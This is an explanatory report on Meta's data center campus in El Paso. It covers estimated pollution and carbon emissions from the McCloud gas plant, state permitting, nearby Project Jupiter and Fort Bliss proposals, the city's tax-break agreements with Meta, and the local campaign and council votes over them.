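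TCEQ approved such a permit for 206 gas generators at a data center outside San Antonio 22 days after the developer applied, The Texas Tribune reports. It allows the 519 MW plant to emit 133 tons of particulate matter and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year. If McCloud had the same emissions per megawatt, the 366 MW plant would emit up to about 94 tons of particulates and 7 tons of formaldehyde a year. But the San Antonio generators are several times larger than McCloud's and may have different pollution controls and running hours.

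ERock's plan for a 3,428-engine plant in Midland County, described in Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026), is a closer comparison. That plant would produce 1,543 MW, or 450 kW per engine, the same as at McCloud. ERock has applied to TCEQ for an air permit there. If the engines and running hours match, a reasonable estimate of McCloud's emissions would be about 24% of the Midland plant's.

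In January 2025, TCEQ introduced a standard permit for gas-fired generators that supply their owner or the grid. A standard permit sets conditions in advance for a class of equipment, so applicants can avoid much of the case-by-case review. It is unclear whether McCloud will use one.

Any diesel generators that Meta installs for backup would also add to the campus's air pollution. Diesel engines usually emit far more nitrogen oxides per MWh than gas engines with catalysts. Backup generators normally run only for tests and outages, but testing many of them on the same hot afternoon could add to an ozone peak.

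Noise is a separate concern for people who live near the engines. If one enclosed engine produced 70 decibels at 23 feet, the 440 engines needed for the average load would together be about 26 decibels louder. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, which would leave about 49 decibels a mile away. That is roughly as loud as a quiet suburb by day, but it would be noticeable on a still desert night. Barriers, terrain and the spread of engines over 31 acres would change the result.

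### Whether the 2026 permit pause reached El Paso

Governor Greg Abbott's August 2026 audit of data centers seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid covered their power and water use, tax incentives and effects on neighborhoods. Abbott stopped new grid connections during the audit. The pause should not have affected Meta's connection, because El Paso is on a different grid.

On September 21, Abbott also told TCEQ to pause permits for data center projects until ERCOT finished its review. TCEQ regulates air pollution and construction runoff statewide, so this second pause could have applied to El Paso.

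According to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026), two environmental groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through despite the pause. TCEQ suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. It resumed normal reviews after Abbott's office told it on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts.

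The pause could have delayed any McCloud permit still pending on September 21 by nearly eight weeks, a meaningful setback for a plant due in 2027. It probably would not have affected a permit issued earlier. It did not stop the separate case at the Public Utility Commission, where the judges issued their recommendation two days after Abbott's letter.

TCEQ resumed issuing permits before the audit's results were public. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects by November 5 and planned to report its findings on December 10. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected that TCEQ was issuing permits without explaining how it would use those findings.

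Permitting could stop again because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on November 3, had promised to keep data center approvals paused until lawmakers pass new laws. If she restores the pause after taking office in January 2027, it will mainly threaten permits the campus does not yet have, including those for later construction and any new gas plants.

### Carbon dioxide from McCloud

Without the plant's filed fuel use, its carbon dioxide can still be estimated from its expected output:

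- At an average load of 198 MW, the plant would generate 1.73 million MWh a year.
- An engine that converts a third of the gas's energy into electricity needs about 10.2 million Btu of gas per MWh.
- Each million Btu of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, so each MWh releases about 1,190 pounds, or 0.6 tons.
- The yearly total is about 1.03 million tons, as much as roughly 200,000 typical cars.

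A combined-cycle plant would emit about 650,000 tons a year for the same output. Using small engines therefore adds nearly 400,000 tons a year, although a large turbine on its own would emit only slightly less than the engines. If McCloud ran at its full 366 MW all year, it would emit about 1.9 million tons.

These figures leave out methane, the main component of natural gas, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide does. If 1% of the gas escaped unburned from wells, pipelines or engines, it would add about 10% to the plant's warming effect over a century.

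McCloud would add a roughly estimated 40% to emissions from the rest of El Paso Electric's supply. The Texas Tribune reports that the utility's record peak was just over 2.3 GW in 2023. If customers' average use was 45% of that peak, they used about 9 million MWh a year. Inside Climate News reports that 41.7% of the utility's supply was carbon-free in 2024, which leaves about 5.2 million MWh from other sources. At half a ton per MWh, a plausible average for older and newer gas plants together, those sources would emit about 2.6 million tons a year.

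### The city's and the utility's climate targets

In December 2025, the City of El Paso submitted a climate action plan to the EPA that aims to cut emissions by 50% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. Net zero means removing as much from the air as is still emitted. The plan does not account for the data centers. City representative Chris Canales told Inside Climate News that the city had not anticipated the McCloud plant, which Canales thought "would run contrary to the City's goals."

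The 2030 target is the more immediate problem. McCloud is due to start in 2027 and could serve Meta alone until 2032, so it would be burning gas throughout the target year. For example, if the city's emissions were 10 million tons when it set the target, it would have to cut them to 5 million. If McCloud added 1 million tons, emissions from all other sources would have to fall to 4 million, a cut of 60% instead of 50%.

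The city could avoid this in its emissions accounting by counting Meta's renewable energy purchases against the plant's emissions, but those purchases will not change what the off-grid engines emit. A useful progress report would list the purchases and the emissions separately.

El Paso Electric aims to supply 80% carbon-free energy by 2035 and 100% by 2045. In 2024, nuclear power supplied 37% of its energy and solar 4.7%. Adding McCloud's output to the utility's estimated 9 million MWh would lower the carbon-free share from 41.7% to about 35%.

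Serving the full campus would make the 2035 target much harder to meet. Without Meta or any other growth, the utility would need about 7.2 million MWh of carbon-free energy a year to reach 80% of its supply. With a 1 GW campus using 7.9 million MWh a year, it would need about 13.5 million, more than three times what it supplied in 2024. El Paso Electric did not answer when Inside Climate News asked how it would meet its targets while adding gas plants. Excluding McCloud from the calculation because it serves one customer would raise the reported carbon-free share without changing emissions.

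### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus that Oracle is building for the AI company OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, about 20 miles from Meta's site. Fortune (2026) reports a size of 1,400 acres and an investment of $165 billion. Construction was under way in October 2026.

The developers first planned to burn gas in conventional power plants. In April 2026, Oracle said it would instead seek 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without the hot flames in which nitrogen oxides mainly form. The developers expect the change to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%.

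The climate benefit is smaller. Oil & Gas Watch estimates that the project would emit about 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year with fuel cells, down from about 14 million under the original plan. Colin Cox, an attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, said this would still be more than New Mexico's three biggest cities emit combined.

The 10.1 million tons a year may be a maximum. Running 2.45 GW of fuel cells all year would produce about 21.5 million MWh, so the figure implies 0.47 tons per MWh. A combined-cycle plant emits about 0.37 tons per MWh, and fuel cells normally emit about the same amount. Developers often give regulators the most a plant could emit, including when its equipment has aged and become less efficient.

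The estimates for local air are also unsettled. Staff at the New Mexico Environment Department noted that some pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The concentration of a pollutant, meaning the amount in the air people breathe, can rise if the plant's layout or the weather data changes, even if total emissions stay the same. A doubled concentration could still be within the legal limit, but the increase needs an explanation before the state relies on the model.

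Water is the smaller problem if Oracle's estimate of about 168,000 gallons a year for maintenance is correct. Neighbors have reason to want that estimate checked. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Eddie Estrada, a weekend pecan farmer six miles from the site, has lost many of his 28 trees to the water shortage and keeps having to deepen his well.

### The Fort Bliss proposal

The Army wants a 3 GW data center complex on Fort Bliss, its base in El Paso. The investment firm Carlyle Group would pay for it, operate it and use most of its capacity, and the military would have its own, more secure section. The planned site is in far East El Paso, less than half an hour's drive from Meta's.

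By April 2026 the Army had chosen Carlyle for exclusive negotiations but had not reached a final agreement. The Army wanted about 100 MW of computing by the end of 2027 and the full 3 GW by 2029. An Army official said that combined-cycle gas turbines were the "most likely" power source and that an environmental review would come before construction. In October the project was still at the planning stage.

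The schedule looks optimistic. El Paso Electric told the state that large turbines could take up to three years to obtain, so the first 100 MW would probably need another source, such as small engines or the grid. The Army had not yet asked the utility for service.

If combined-cycle plants supplied 3 GW of demand at a 90% load factor, they would generate about 23.7 million MWh and emit about 8.9 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Solar power or a smaller complex would lower emissions, and less efficient turbines would raise them.

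How the Fort Bliss plants are cooled could affect El Paso's water supply more than anything at Meta's campus. A combined-cycle plant with evaporative cooling consumes around 200 gallons per MWh. At that rate, the Fort Bliss plants would use about 4.7 billion gallons a year, which is 27 times the projection for Meta's campus and about 12% of what El Paso Water delivers. They would use very little water with dry cooling.

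The Army says the complex will be "water neutral" but has not explained how. The base gets most of its water from its own wells, which draw on the Hueco Bolson, the city's main aquifer. El Paso Water's limits on Meta would not apply to those wells.

### Adding up the three projects

| Project | Planned demand | Power source | Greenhouse gases, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta campus | 1 GW | McCloud's gas engines and El Paso Electric's system | 1.0 million from McCloud alone |
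| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | Gas fuel cells | 10.1 million, from the developers |
| Fort Bliss | 3 GW | Probably combined-cycle gas | 8.9 million, estimated above |

The three data centers would need up to 6.45 GW, nearly three times El Paso Electric's record peak. Their emissions total about 20 million tons a year. If gas also supplied the rest of Meta's gigawatt, with emissions at the combined-cycle rate, the Meta campus's emissions would rise to about 3.3 million tons a year and the total to more than 22 million.

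Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje compare the three projects' emissions to those of more than two million cars, but 20 million tons is closer to the emissions of four million cars. Project Jupiter's maximum emissions alone equal those of about two million. Their figure may assume lower running rates or a smaller gas plant at Fort Bliss. The Fort Bliss estimate is the least certain part of the total because the Army has not settled on a design.

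The water figures cannot be added in the same way. Oracle's estimate covers water for maintaining a closed system, Meta's projection covers delivered water, most of which evaporates, and the Army has published no figure.

### How separate reviews can miss a combined effect

Regulators reviewing an air permit usually check whether one plant would push pollution over a limit. Suppose the air already contains 94% of the permitted amount of a pollutant, and each of three new plants would add 3%. Each plant would pass if reviewed alone, because it would bring the total to only 97%, but all three together would bring it to 103%, which is over the limit.

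Regulators can account for the combined pollution from neighboring plants by including those plants in their models, as the most thorough reviews do. But air monitors cannot measure pollution from plants that are not yet running, and smaller projects may qualify for permits that require little modeling. Whether the combined pollution is counted then depends on whether each regulator knows about the other projects and has to include them.

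TCEQ handles permits in Texas, and the New Mexico Environment Department handles them in New Mexico. Chaparral, a New Mexico community represented by State Rep. Sarah Silva, is across the state line from Meta's site. New Mexico can regulate air quality and noise within its borders, but not at the Texas site a few hundred yards away. Residents of west El Paso likewise have no say over Project Jupiter in New Mexico, even though they share an aquifer with it.

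New Mexico has written greenhouse gas targets into law, while Texas has not. But in 2025 New Mexico passed a law that lets large facilities such as Project Jupiter generate their own power from gas and exempts those systems from the state's renewable energy requirements. Silva wants federal regulation because emissions cross state lines.

The Army is a third decision-maker at Fort Bliss, because it decides whether to lease the land and conducts its own environmental review. The gas plants there should still need state permits, since federal law generally requires military bases to follow state air pollution rules.

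That review could be the best remaining chance to study the combined effect, because the Fort Bliss project is the only one of the three not yet under construction. The Army could model the three projects' combined emissions on hot, still days and how their wells and cooling systems would draw on the aquifers in a drought. It could not change the permits for Meta or Oracle, but it could still choose cleaner power, dry cooling or a smaller complex for its own site.

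## The city's agreements with Meta and the opposition to them

In December 2023, El Paso sold Meta the campus site for $8.5 million and agreed to give up 80% of its property tax on each phase of the project for 25 years. To keep the full tax breaks, Meta must invest $800 million and provide 50 jobs. Its later promises of more than $10 billion and 300 permanent jobs are not in the agreements. In June 2026, the city council voted down a proposal to end the main incentive agreement, after outside lawyers estimated the damages for ending it at $370 million to $760 million. Meta can leave that agreement at any time, but the city can end it without risking damages only if Meta breaks its terms.

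### The land and the roads

The site was public land. El Paso Water originally managed it, and it passed to the city for industrial development before any talks with Meta, according to the City of El Paso. Meta paid $8.5 million for 1,039 acres, or about $8,200 an acre. Desert land can be worth little until it has roads and utilities, so only an independent appraisal could show whether the price was fair.

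The city committed more money to nearby roads than it received for the land. Meta must rebuild about 7,500 feet of Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue as a four-lane divided road by December 2028. The city will reimburse half the cost, up to $7.5 million, or $9 million if the work runs over the estimate. City records posted by Celaya Solutions show up to $5 million more for the intersection with US 54. The $7.5 million and $5 million add up to the $12.5 million that Mendoza-Moyers reports. The money comes from a fund that El Paso Electric agreed to pay into when the city approved the utility's sale in 2020.

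The city's website lists the $5 million for the intersection among the project's benefits, although according to the records it came from that city fund. Meta told the council it had invested more than $10 million in local roads, but did not say whether that was before or after reimbursement. The city will own the rebuilt avenue, and other residents of the Northeast will use it too.

### How the tax breaks work

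The city gives up 80% of its property tax on each phase in two stages:

- **Years 1 to 10:** Under the City of El Paso's *Tax Abatement Agreement*, Meta does not pay 80% of the tax on the buildings, the computers and the increase in the land's value. State law limits an abatement to ten years.
- **Years 11 to 25:** Under a "380 agreement", named after the chapter of Texas law that lets cities make grants to businesses, Meta pays the full tax and the city returns 80% of it.

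Published accounts give the length of the deal as 15, 25 or 35 years. The contracts provide a ten-year abatement followed by 15 years of grants, 25 years in all, and expire after 35 years. The city's website instead places the abatement within the 15 years.

If Meta reports phase 1 complete in 2028, for example, the abatement will cover 2029 to 2038 and the grants will cover taxes for 2039 to 2053. The first year for which Meta will owe the full tax and get none of it back will be 2054. The contracts expire around December 2058, so Meta would lose some of the grants for any phase it reports complete after 2032.

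Meta can claim the tax breaks for up to five phases, each worth at least $800 million. The agreements set no maximum value for a phase, and anything Meta adds after the last phase counts as part of that phase. Replacement computers also qualify. The whole $14 billion campus could therefore receive the terms the council approved when the announced investment was $800 million.

### What Meta must do and what it has promised

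Meta told the council in June 2026 that its investment and job commitments were "formalized through binding agreements." That is true only of the original, much smaller amounts:

| Subject | In the city's agreements | Meta's later figure | If Meta falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $800 million | More than $10 billion | The city can end the agreements if Meta misses $800 million |
| Permanent jobs | 50 | 300 | The tax breaks shrink below 50 jobs |
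| Construction jobs | None | More than 4,000 at peak | No penalty |
| Local suppliers | An intention to make reasonable efforts | More than 130 companies so far | No penalty |
| Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue | Rebuilt by December 2028 | No change | Phase 1 loses one year of grants for each year of delay |

Even the $800 million and the 50 jobs are only conditions for receiving the tax breaks, so the city could not sue to make Meta deliver them. Under the 380 agreement, Meta has "no obligation to construct" anything and may end the agreement at any time.

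The investment condition no longer matters much, because Meta contributed land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion to the BlackRock venture, nearly three times the minimum. Meta still has to open at least part of a building within seven years of when it began laying footings.

If Meta did not meet the investment condition, it would have to repay any taxes the city had abated. But the abatement begins only after Meta reports that it has spent the $800 million, so there would probably be nothing to repay.

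Meta has four years after the completion deadline to provide the 50 required jobs. If crews began laying footings around the start of 2026, Meta would not have to provide them until about 2037, after some eight years of tax breaks. Its initial lease could end in 2032, about five years before the jobs are due.

Each job must pay at least the area's median wage, with a floor of $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. The 50-job minimum covers all phases together, and other employers at the site can provide some of the jobs. Meta loses 8 percentage points of its 80% tax break for each job below 50, so it would get a 40% break with 45 jobs and none that year with 40 or fewer. Meta will easily avoid this penalty if it employs anything close to the 300 people it has promised.

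### Tax forgone and tax received

Suppose the taxable value of one phase stays at $800 million and the city's tax rate is $0.80 per $100 of value. The full tax would be $6.4 million a year, of which the city would give up $5.12 million and keep $1.28 million.

A real phase would lose value as its buildings and computers aged. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, lists the tax breaks at about $110 million over 25 years, with $73 million from the city and $36 million from the county. If $73 million is 80% of the city's tax, the full amount is about $91 million and the city keeps $18 million:

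| One phase over 25 years | Full city tax | City gives up | City keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value stays at $800 million | $160 million | $128 million | $32 million |
| Based on the $73 million estimate | $91 million | $73 million | $18 million |

At the same tax rate, the second row implies an average taxable value of about $456 million, which is plausible for a phase that starts at $800 million.

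The City of El Paso says it will receive much more, $83.4 million per phase. Five phases would bring in $417 million, which matches its April 2026 projection of more than $400 million over 25 years. But if the city gives up $73 million per phase, its 20% share of the property tax provides only about $18 million of the $83.4 million. The other $65 million would have to come from other sources, such as sales tax on construction materials, fees or property tax from before the abatement starts.

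The city tax Meta owes before its tax break begins could be large. The break begins the year after Meta reports a phase complete, so until then Meta should owe the full city tax on its land and unfinished buildings. If the appraisal district valued them at $2.3 billion, one year's tax would be about $18 million, as much as the city would keep from a typical phase over 25 years. But appraisers may value unfinished buildings well below their cost. The city has not published the calculation behind the $83.4 million.

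The city says the revenue from one phase equals about $14 to $15 a year per household, or enough to pay 24 to 27 police officers for 25 years. It estimates that the city and county together will give up as much as $550 million over all five phases.

That total appears to be based on five phases of $800 million, or $4 billion in all. If the tax breaks grew in proportion, they would be worth about $1.9 billion for a $14 billion campus. Expensive AI chips, which the $14 billion does not include, would raise that value further. The city would also collect more tax, but Meta would still save $4 for every $1 it paid in city property tax.

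The cost per job is high under either estimate. Phase 1 costs the city and county about $2.2 million for each of the 50 required jobs. Five phases would cost $11 million per required job, or $1.8 million per job if Meta employs 300 people.

El Paso's deal is not unusual in Texas. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers and guaranteeing 465 jobs in total. The tax revenue given up comes to more than $2 million per guaranteed job. About half of the agreements required no jobs.

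### Why supporters backed the deal

Supporters see the campus mainly as a source of tax revenue. Jon Barela, chief executive of the Borderplex Alliance, a regional economic development group, told El Paso Matters that residents had been "clamoring" to shift more of the tax burden from homes to businesses. The site generated no property tax while the city owned it, so even a fifth of the normal amount is new revenue.

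Barela also pointed to the Ysleta school district, El Paso Community College and University Medical Center, which have not given Meta tax breaks. The city projects that other local bodies will receive more than $1 billion from the campus over 25 years. School districts may gain less than they collect in taxes, because Texas reduces state aid to a district as its taxable property grows.

Whether the incentives were worthwhile depends partly on whether Meta would have come without them. In the 380 agreement, the city accepted that Meta would not have. Dick Lavine, a former analyst for the policy group Every Texan, told The Texas Tribune that "taxes is far from the most important" factor when companies choose a location. Meta said it chose El Paso for its infrastructure, energy and workers.

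With the incentives, the city keeps 20% of its property tax from Meta. Without them, it would have received all of that tax if Meta came anyway and none if it did not. By a rough calculation that counts only city property tax, the incentives raised the city's expected revenue only if the chance of Meta coming anyway was below 20%. People who accept the same numbers can still disagree about the incentives because they estimate that chance differently.

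Counting other local bodies' taxes as well changes the result. With the incentives, the city and those bodies would collect about $1.1 billion in property tax. Without the incentives, they would collect about $1.6 billion if Meta still came. On these figures, the incentives make sense if the chance of Meta coming without them is no higher than about two in three. Neither calculation accounts for the cost of serving the campus or for its pollution.

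Construction will provide far more jobs than the finished campus. If an average of 3,000 people worked on the site for three years at $60,000 a year, they would earn $540 million. Meta did not say in its letter how many of its workers live in El Paso, which determines how much of that money stays in the area.

Suppliers may provide longer-lasting work. Faith Technologies, an electrical contractor, has invested about $80 million in El Paso to make equipment for the campus and other customers, and expects to support more than 200 jobs. Barela expects Meta to attract other companies. In September 2025, the council gave incentives worth $875,000, or about $29,000 per job, to Ferveret, a data center cooling startup that promised 30 jobs. Incentives for suppliers may therefore be a much cheaper way to create jobs.

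Supporters also cite Los Lunas, New Mexico, where Meta began building a data center in 2015. State officials say the population there grew by 20% in a decade, compared with 1% for New Mexico as a whole, and they credit the data center. But Los Lunas has fewer than 20,000 people and is close enough to Albuquerque for its residents to commute. A few hundred jobs would have a much smaller effect on El Paso, a city of about 700,000.

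### What the public knew when the council voted

The council prepared the deal in public, but under a name few residents would have recognized. It adopted tax abatement guidelines on October 24, 2023, and put the site in a special tax zone on November 21. The City of El Paso's *Public Hearing Notice* (2023) announced a hearing on the abatement for 9 a.m. on December 5.

On the morning of December 4, *El Paso city council and county commissioners to approve $8.57 million land sale* (Spencer, 2023) could identify the buyer only as Wurldwide LLC. The city and county named Meta in a press release later that day, after their first votes. People who learned of Meta's role from the release had less than a day to prepare for the hearing.

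This kind of secrecy is common. KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026) describes many such deals as negotiated in secret through shell companies. A rich company has a legitimate reason to hide its name while negotiating for land, because sellers may raise the price if they know who is buying. That reason is weaker here because the city was selling the land and also had to approve the tax breaks.

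The 380 agreement also limits what residents can learn now. If someone requests public records about the project, the city must tell Meta within two business days and give it time to object. The city must also ask the state attorney general to block the release of anything that qualifies as confidential business information. City inspectors may visit only in years when Meta files certain reports, and Meta can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

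The council voted two years before El Paso Electric applied to build the McCloud plant, so most of the later surprises were about power. The Texas Tribune reported that Verónica Carbajal of the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition said residents had heard that Meta would rely on renewable energy, and that nobody had told them the utility would build a gas plant.

City representative Chris Canales, who voted for the deal in 2023, made a similar complaint. He told El Paso Matters that he thought Meta had said it would use something other than gas, though he called the change "not a huge thing," Perez reports. Canales wanted Meta held to its public commitments on renewable energy, including solar panels on the site. The council could have made those commitments binding in 2023, but the agreement it signed left alternative energy to Meta's discretion.

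In 2023, the council could have limited the tax breaks to the $800 million project it was considering, or required a new vote for a much larger one, even though it could not have known how large the campus would become.

### The campaign against the contracts

By January 2026, the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition, an economic and environmental justice group, was calling on the city, county and utilities to end their contracts with Meta. Carbajal said the coalition's members had read the contracts and concluded that the promise of renewable energy was "an illusion."

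The city responded in April with a public briefing on its legal position. It said the agreements were enforceable and that ending them without cause could cost more than $1 billion. Mayor Renard Johnson stressed that the previous council had approved the deal and that most current council members had not taken part.

Rep. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, asked Meta on March 25 to hold a public listening session. Escobar (2026) repeated the request on April 27, five days after the Army held a session on its proposed data center at Fort Bliss. She argued that Meta should meet the same standard, and asked the mayor and County Judge Ricardo Samaniego, who heads the county government, to help persuade the company to take part.

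In its June 9 letter to the council, Meta listed meetings with elected officials, business groups, schools and nonprofits, and invited council members to tour one of its other data centers. The meetings did not let residents question the company directly, and Meta did not offer a public session in the letter.

Council member Josh Acevedo took up the demand to end the tax breaks. He held a community meeting on the idea, according to Construction Reporter's *Plan to Revoke El Paso Tax Incentive for Meta Data Center*, and then brought it to the council with Lily Limón. Both had joined the council after the 2023 vote.

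### The June 2026 council votes

On June 9, the council considered Item 37, a proposal from Limón and Acevedo to direct the city manager and city attorney to negotiate an end to the contract (Ardila, 2026, *El Paso residents, organizations seek to end Meta data center contract*). Nearly 200 people signed up to speak, and most supported ending the contract, according to KRWG's *El Paso residents angry over data center deal and more* (2026). The council voted the item down after eight hours of discussion (Polk, 2026, *ABC-7 Xtra Sunday*).

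The turnout showed that opposition had spread well beyond the groups that started the campaign. The speakers were not a representative sample of the city, though, since opponents of a project are more likely than supporters to spend a day at city hall.

The risk of a large lawsuit gave council members a reason to vote against ending the incentives, even if they disliked the deal. Gallegos notes that ending them would not have stopped construction, because Meta already owned the land.

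Two weeks later, the council's agenda included a proposal to negotiate a community benefits agreement with Meta. In such an agreement, a developer makes binding promises to the surrounding community. This one would cover hiring, environmental protections and spending, according to *City Council to vote to begin negotiating Community Benefits Agreement* (Griego, 2026).

That approach carries much less legal risk, and it could turn some of Meta's voluntary promises into obligations. The 300 jobs would be an obvious place to start, because Meta says it will provide them. But the council can only ask for such an agreement, since Meta already has its land and tax breaks.

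It is unclear whether the dispute affected El Paso's local elections in November 2026. Data centers were also an issue in the governor's race, but voters had many other reasons to choose Gina Hinojosa over Greg Abbott, so her victory is weak evidence of public opinion on Meta's campus.

### What ending the agreements would involve

The city can end the agreements without penalty only if Meta breaks them. It must first give notice and allow at least 60 days to fix most problems, and Meta's lenders can have 120 days. Even then, the city could end the agreements only for the phase with the problem, and Meta could usually keep the money it had already saved.

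The city would breach the agreements if it ended them without such a reason. *Potential legal impacts from breaking data center agreement* (Polk, 2026) reports that the law firm Husch Blackwell told the council damages could total $370 million to $760 million. The city might also have to repay the $8.5 million land price. It budgets only hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for litigation.

The lower estimate is close to the $365 million that the city's tax breaks would be worth over five phases, so the lawyers may have based it on Meta's lost savings. If so, the city could owe about as much in damages as it would gain in extra tax by ending the deal, and it would probably have to pay the damages much sooner than it collected the tax. The April warning of more than $1 billion may have included losses that the June estimate left out, such as consequential damages (indirect losses caused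 by a breach).

Both sides waived most claims for consequential damages in the 380 agreement, but the waiver does not cover bad faith or willful misconduct. Meta could argue that a deliberate cancellation qualifies as either. The losing side in court would also have to pay the winner's reasonable legal fees.

Texas cities are immune from many lawsuits, but El Paso waived its immunity as far as necessary to enforce the agreement. A court could order the city to keep making the grants, so Meta might not have to settle for damages. If the council refused to budget for the grants, Meta could sue, and the agreement would run an extra year for each year the council refused.

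Item 37 was also narrower than the public debate suggested. Polk describes it as a proposal to end the 380 agreement, which is legally separate from the tax abatement. Ending only the 380 agreement would have saved the city the later grants, the first of which is not due until about 2040, but left the ten-year abatement in place for every phase.

Renegotiation avoids these risks but requires Meta's agreement, and the city has already given away much of what it could offer. It has promised fast permits, waived most of its fees and agreed to help Meta obtain approvals from other agencies. If Meta buys more land within half a mile, the 380 agreement will automatically cover that land too.

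The BlackRock venture gave the city no new chance to revisit the agreements, because they let Meta sell the property, lease it back and keep the tax breaks without the city's consent. Meta can also transfer its rights to a future owner or tenant by giving notice, so if it leaves when its first lease ends, the tax breaks could pass to another company that meets the conditions.

### What other public bodies can do

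El Paso County may have more leverage than the city. In February 2026, it postponed a change to its own incentive agreement with Wurldwide so staff could gather more information, according to Hoodline's *El Paso County Slams Brakes on Meta's Massive Data Hub Deal* (2026). The county did not explain the change. If Meta wants the change, commissioners could ask for firmer job commitments or more disclosure in return. Rejecting it would leave the existing agreement in force.

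El Paso Water must also honor its contract with Meta, including the limits on Meta's water use. The utility's board can still change the rates and drought rules that apply to all very large users.

The Texas Legislature has the broadest powers. When it meets in January 2027, it could limit local tax breaks, require companies to reveal their names before a vote or set a minimum number of jobs. Public Citizen (2026) asked a Texas House committee in August for a moratorium on new data centers, limits on local tax breaks and more authority for counties.

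Lawmakers would have a harder time canceling El Paso's existing deal, because the Texas Constitution forbids laws that impair contracts. If a new law did block the grants, the city and Meta would have to spend at least 30 days trying to amend their agreement to preserve its original purpose.

State lawmakers could more easily change the state's own sales tax exemption for data centers. A large data center can qualify with 40 jobs and $500 million of investment, according to Public Citizen. El Paso's conditions are slightly stricter. Public Citizen wants to end both the state exemption and local tax breaks, but acknowledges that local governments use tax-break agreements to gain some influence over projects. If cities lost these agreements without gaining other powers, they could have less influence over projects even as they collected more tax revenue.

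Congress could require data centers nationwide to disclose their power and water use, or change federal pollution rules, but it cannot rewrite the city's contracts. It has more direct influence over the Fort Bliss project, which would be on federal land. On Meta's campus, Escobar has relied mainly on public pressure.

### Rules for future data centers

The council approved El Paso's first data center policy framework in July 2026, after public meetings and an online survey. The framework applies to future large projects, according to *El Paso City Council approves data center policy framework* (Gallegos, 2026). Before the approval, the city said the framework would outline ways to include community benefits agreements in negotiations with developers.

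A city has the most bargaining power before it sells land or approves tax breaks. Tucson, Arizona, for example, rejected an Amazon-led data center that would have used 2 million gallons of water a day. El Paso could limit the value of the next applicant's tax breaks, require a new vote if the project grows, and ask the applicant to put its full investment and job forecasts in the contract.

These conditions would have less effect on a developer that wanted neither city land nor incentives. The city's existing rules allow data centers in industrial zones and some commercial ones with no special design requirements, though noise limits apply, including 50 decibels at night near homes. If the city required a special permit for the largest data centers, the council would get a vote even on those that sought no land or incentives.

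Meta's agreement could complicate such a change because the city promised not to adopt rules that target the data center industry or adversely affect it. Meta could argue that a strict new ordinance would break this promise even if its own campus were exempt, although the company might see little reason to fight rules that apply only to competitors.

New rules can apply to Meta's campus if they cover the whole city and the council reasonably finds them necessary for public health and safety. A citywide limit on generator noise might qualify, for example, but one written only for data centers would not. The agreement also bars city staff from recommending or supporting a new tax aimed at data centers while it is in effect, possibly until 2058.
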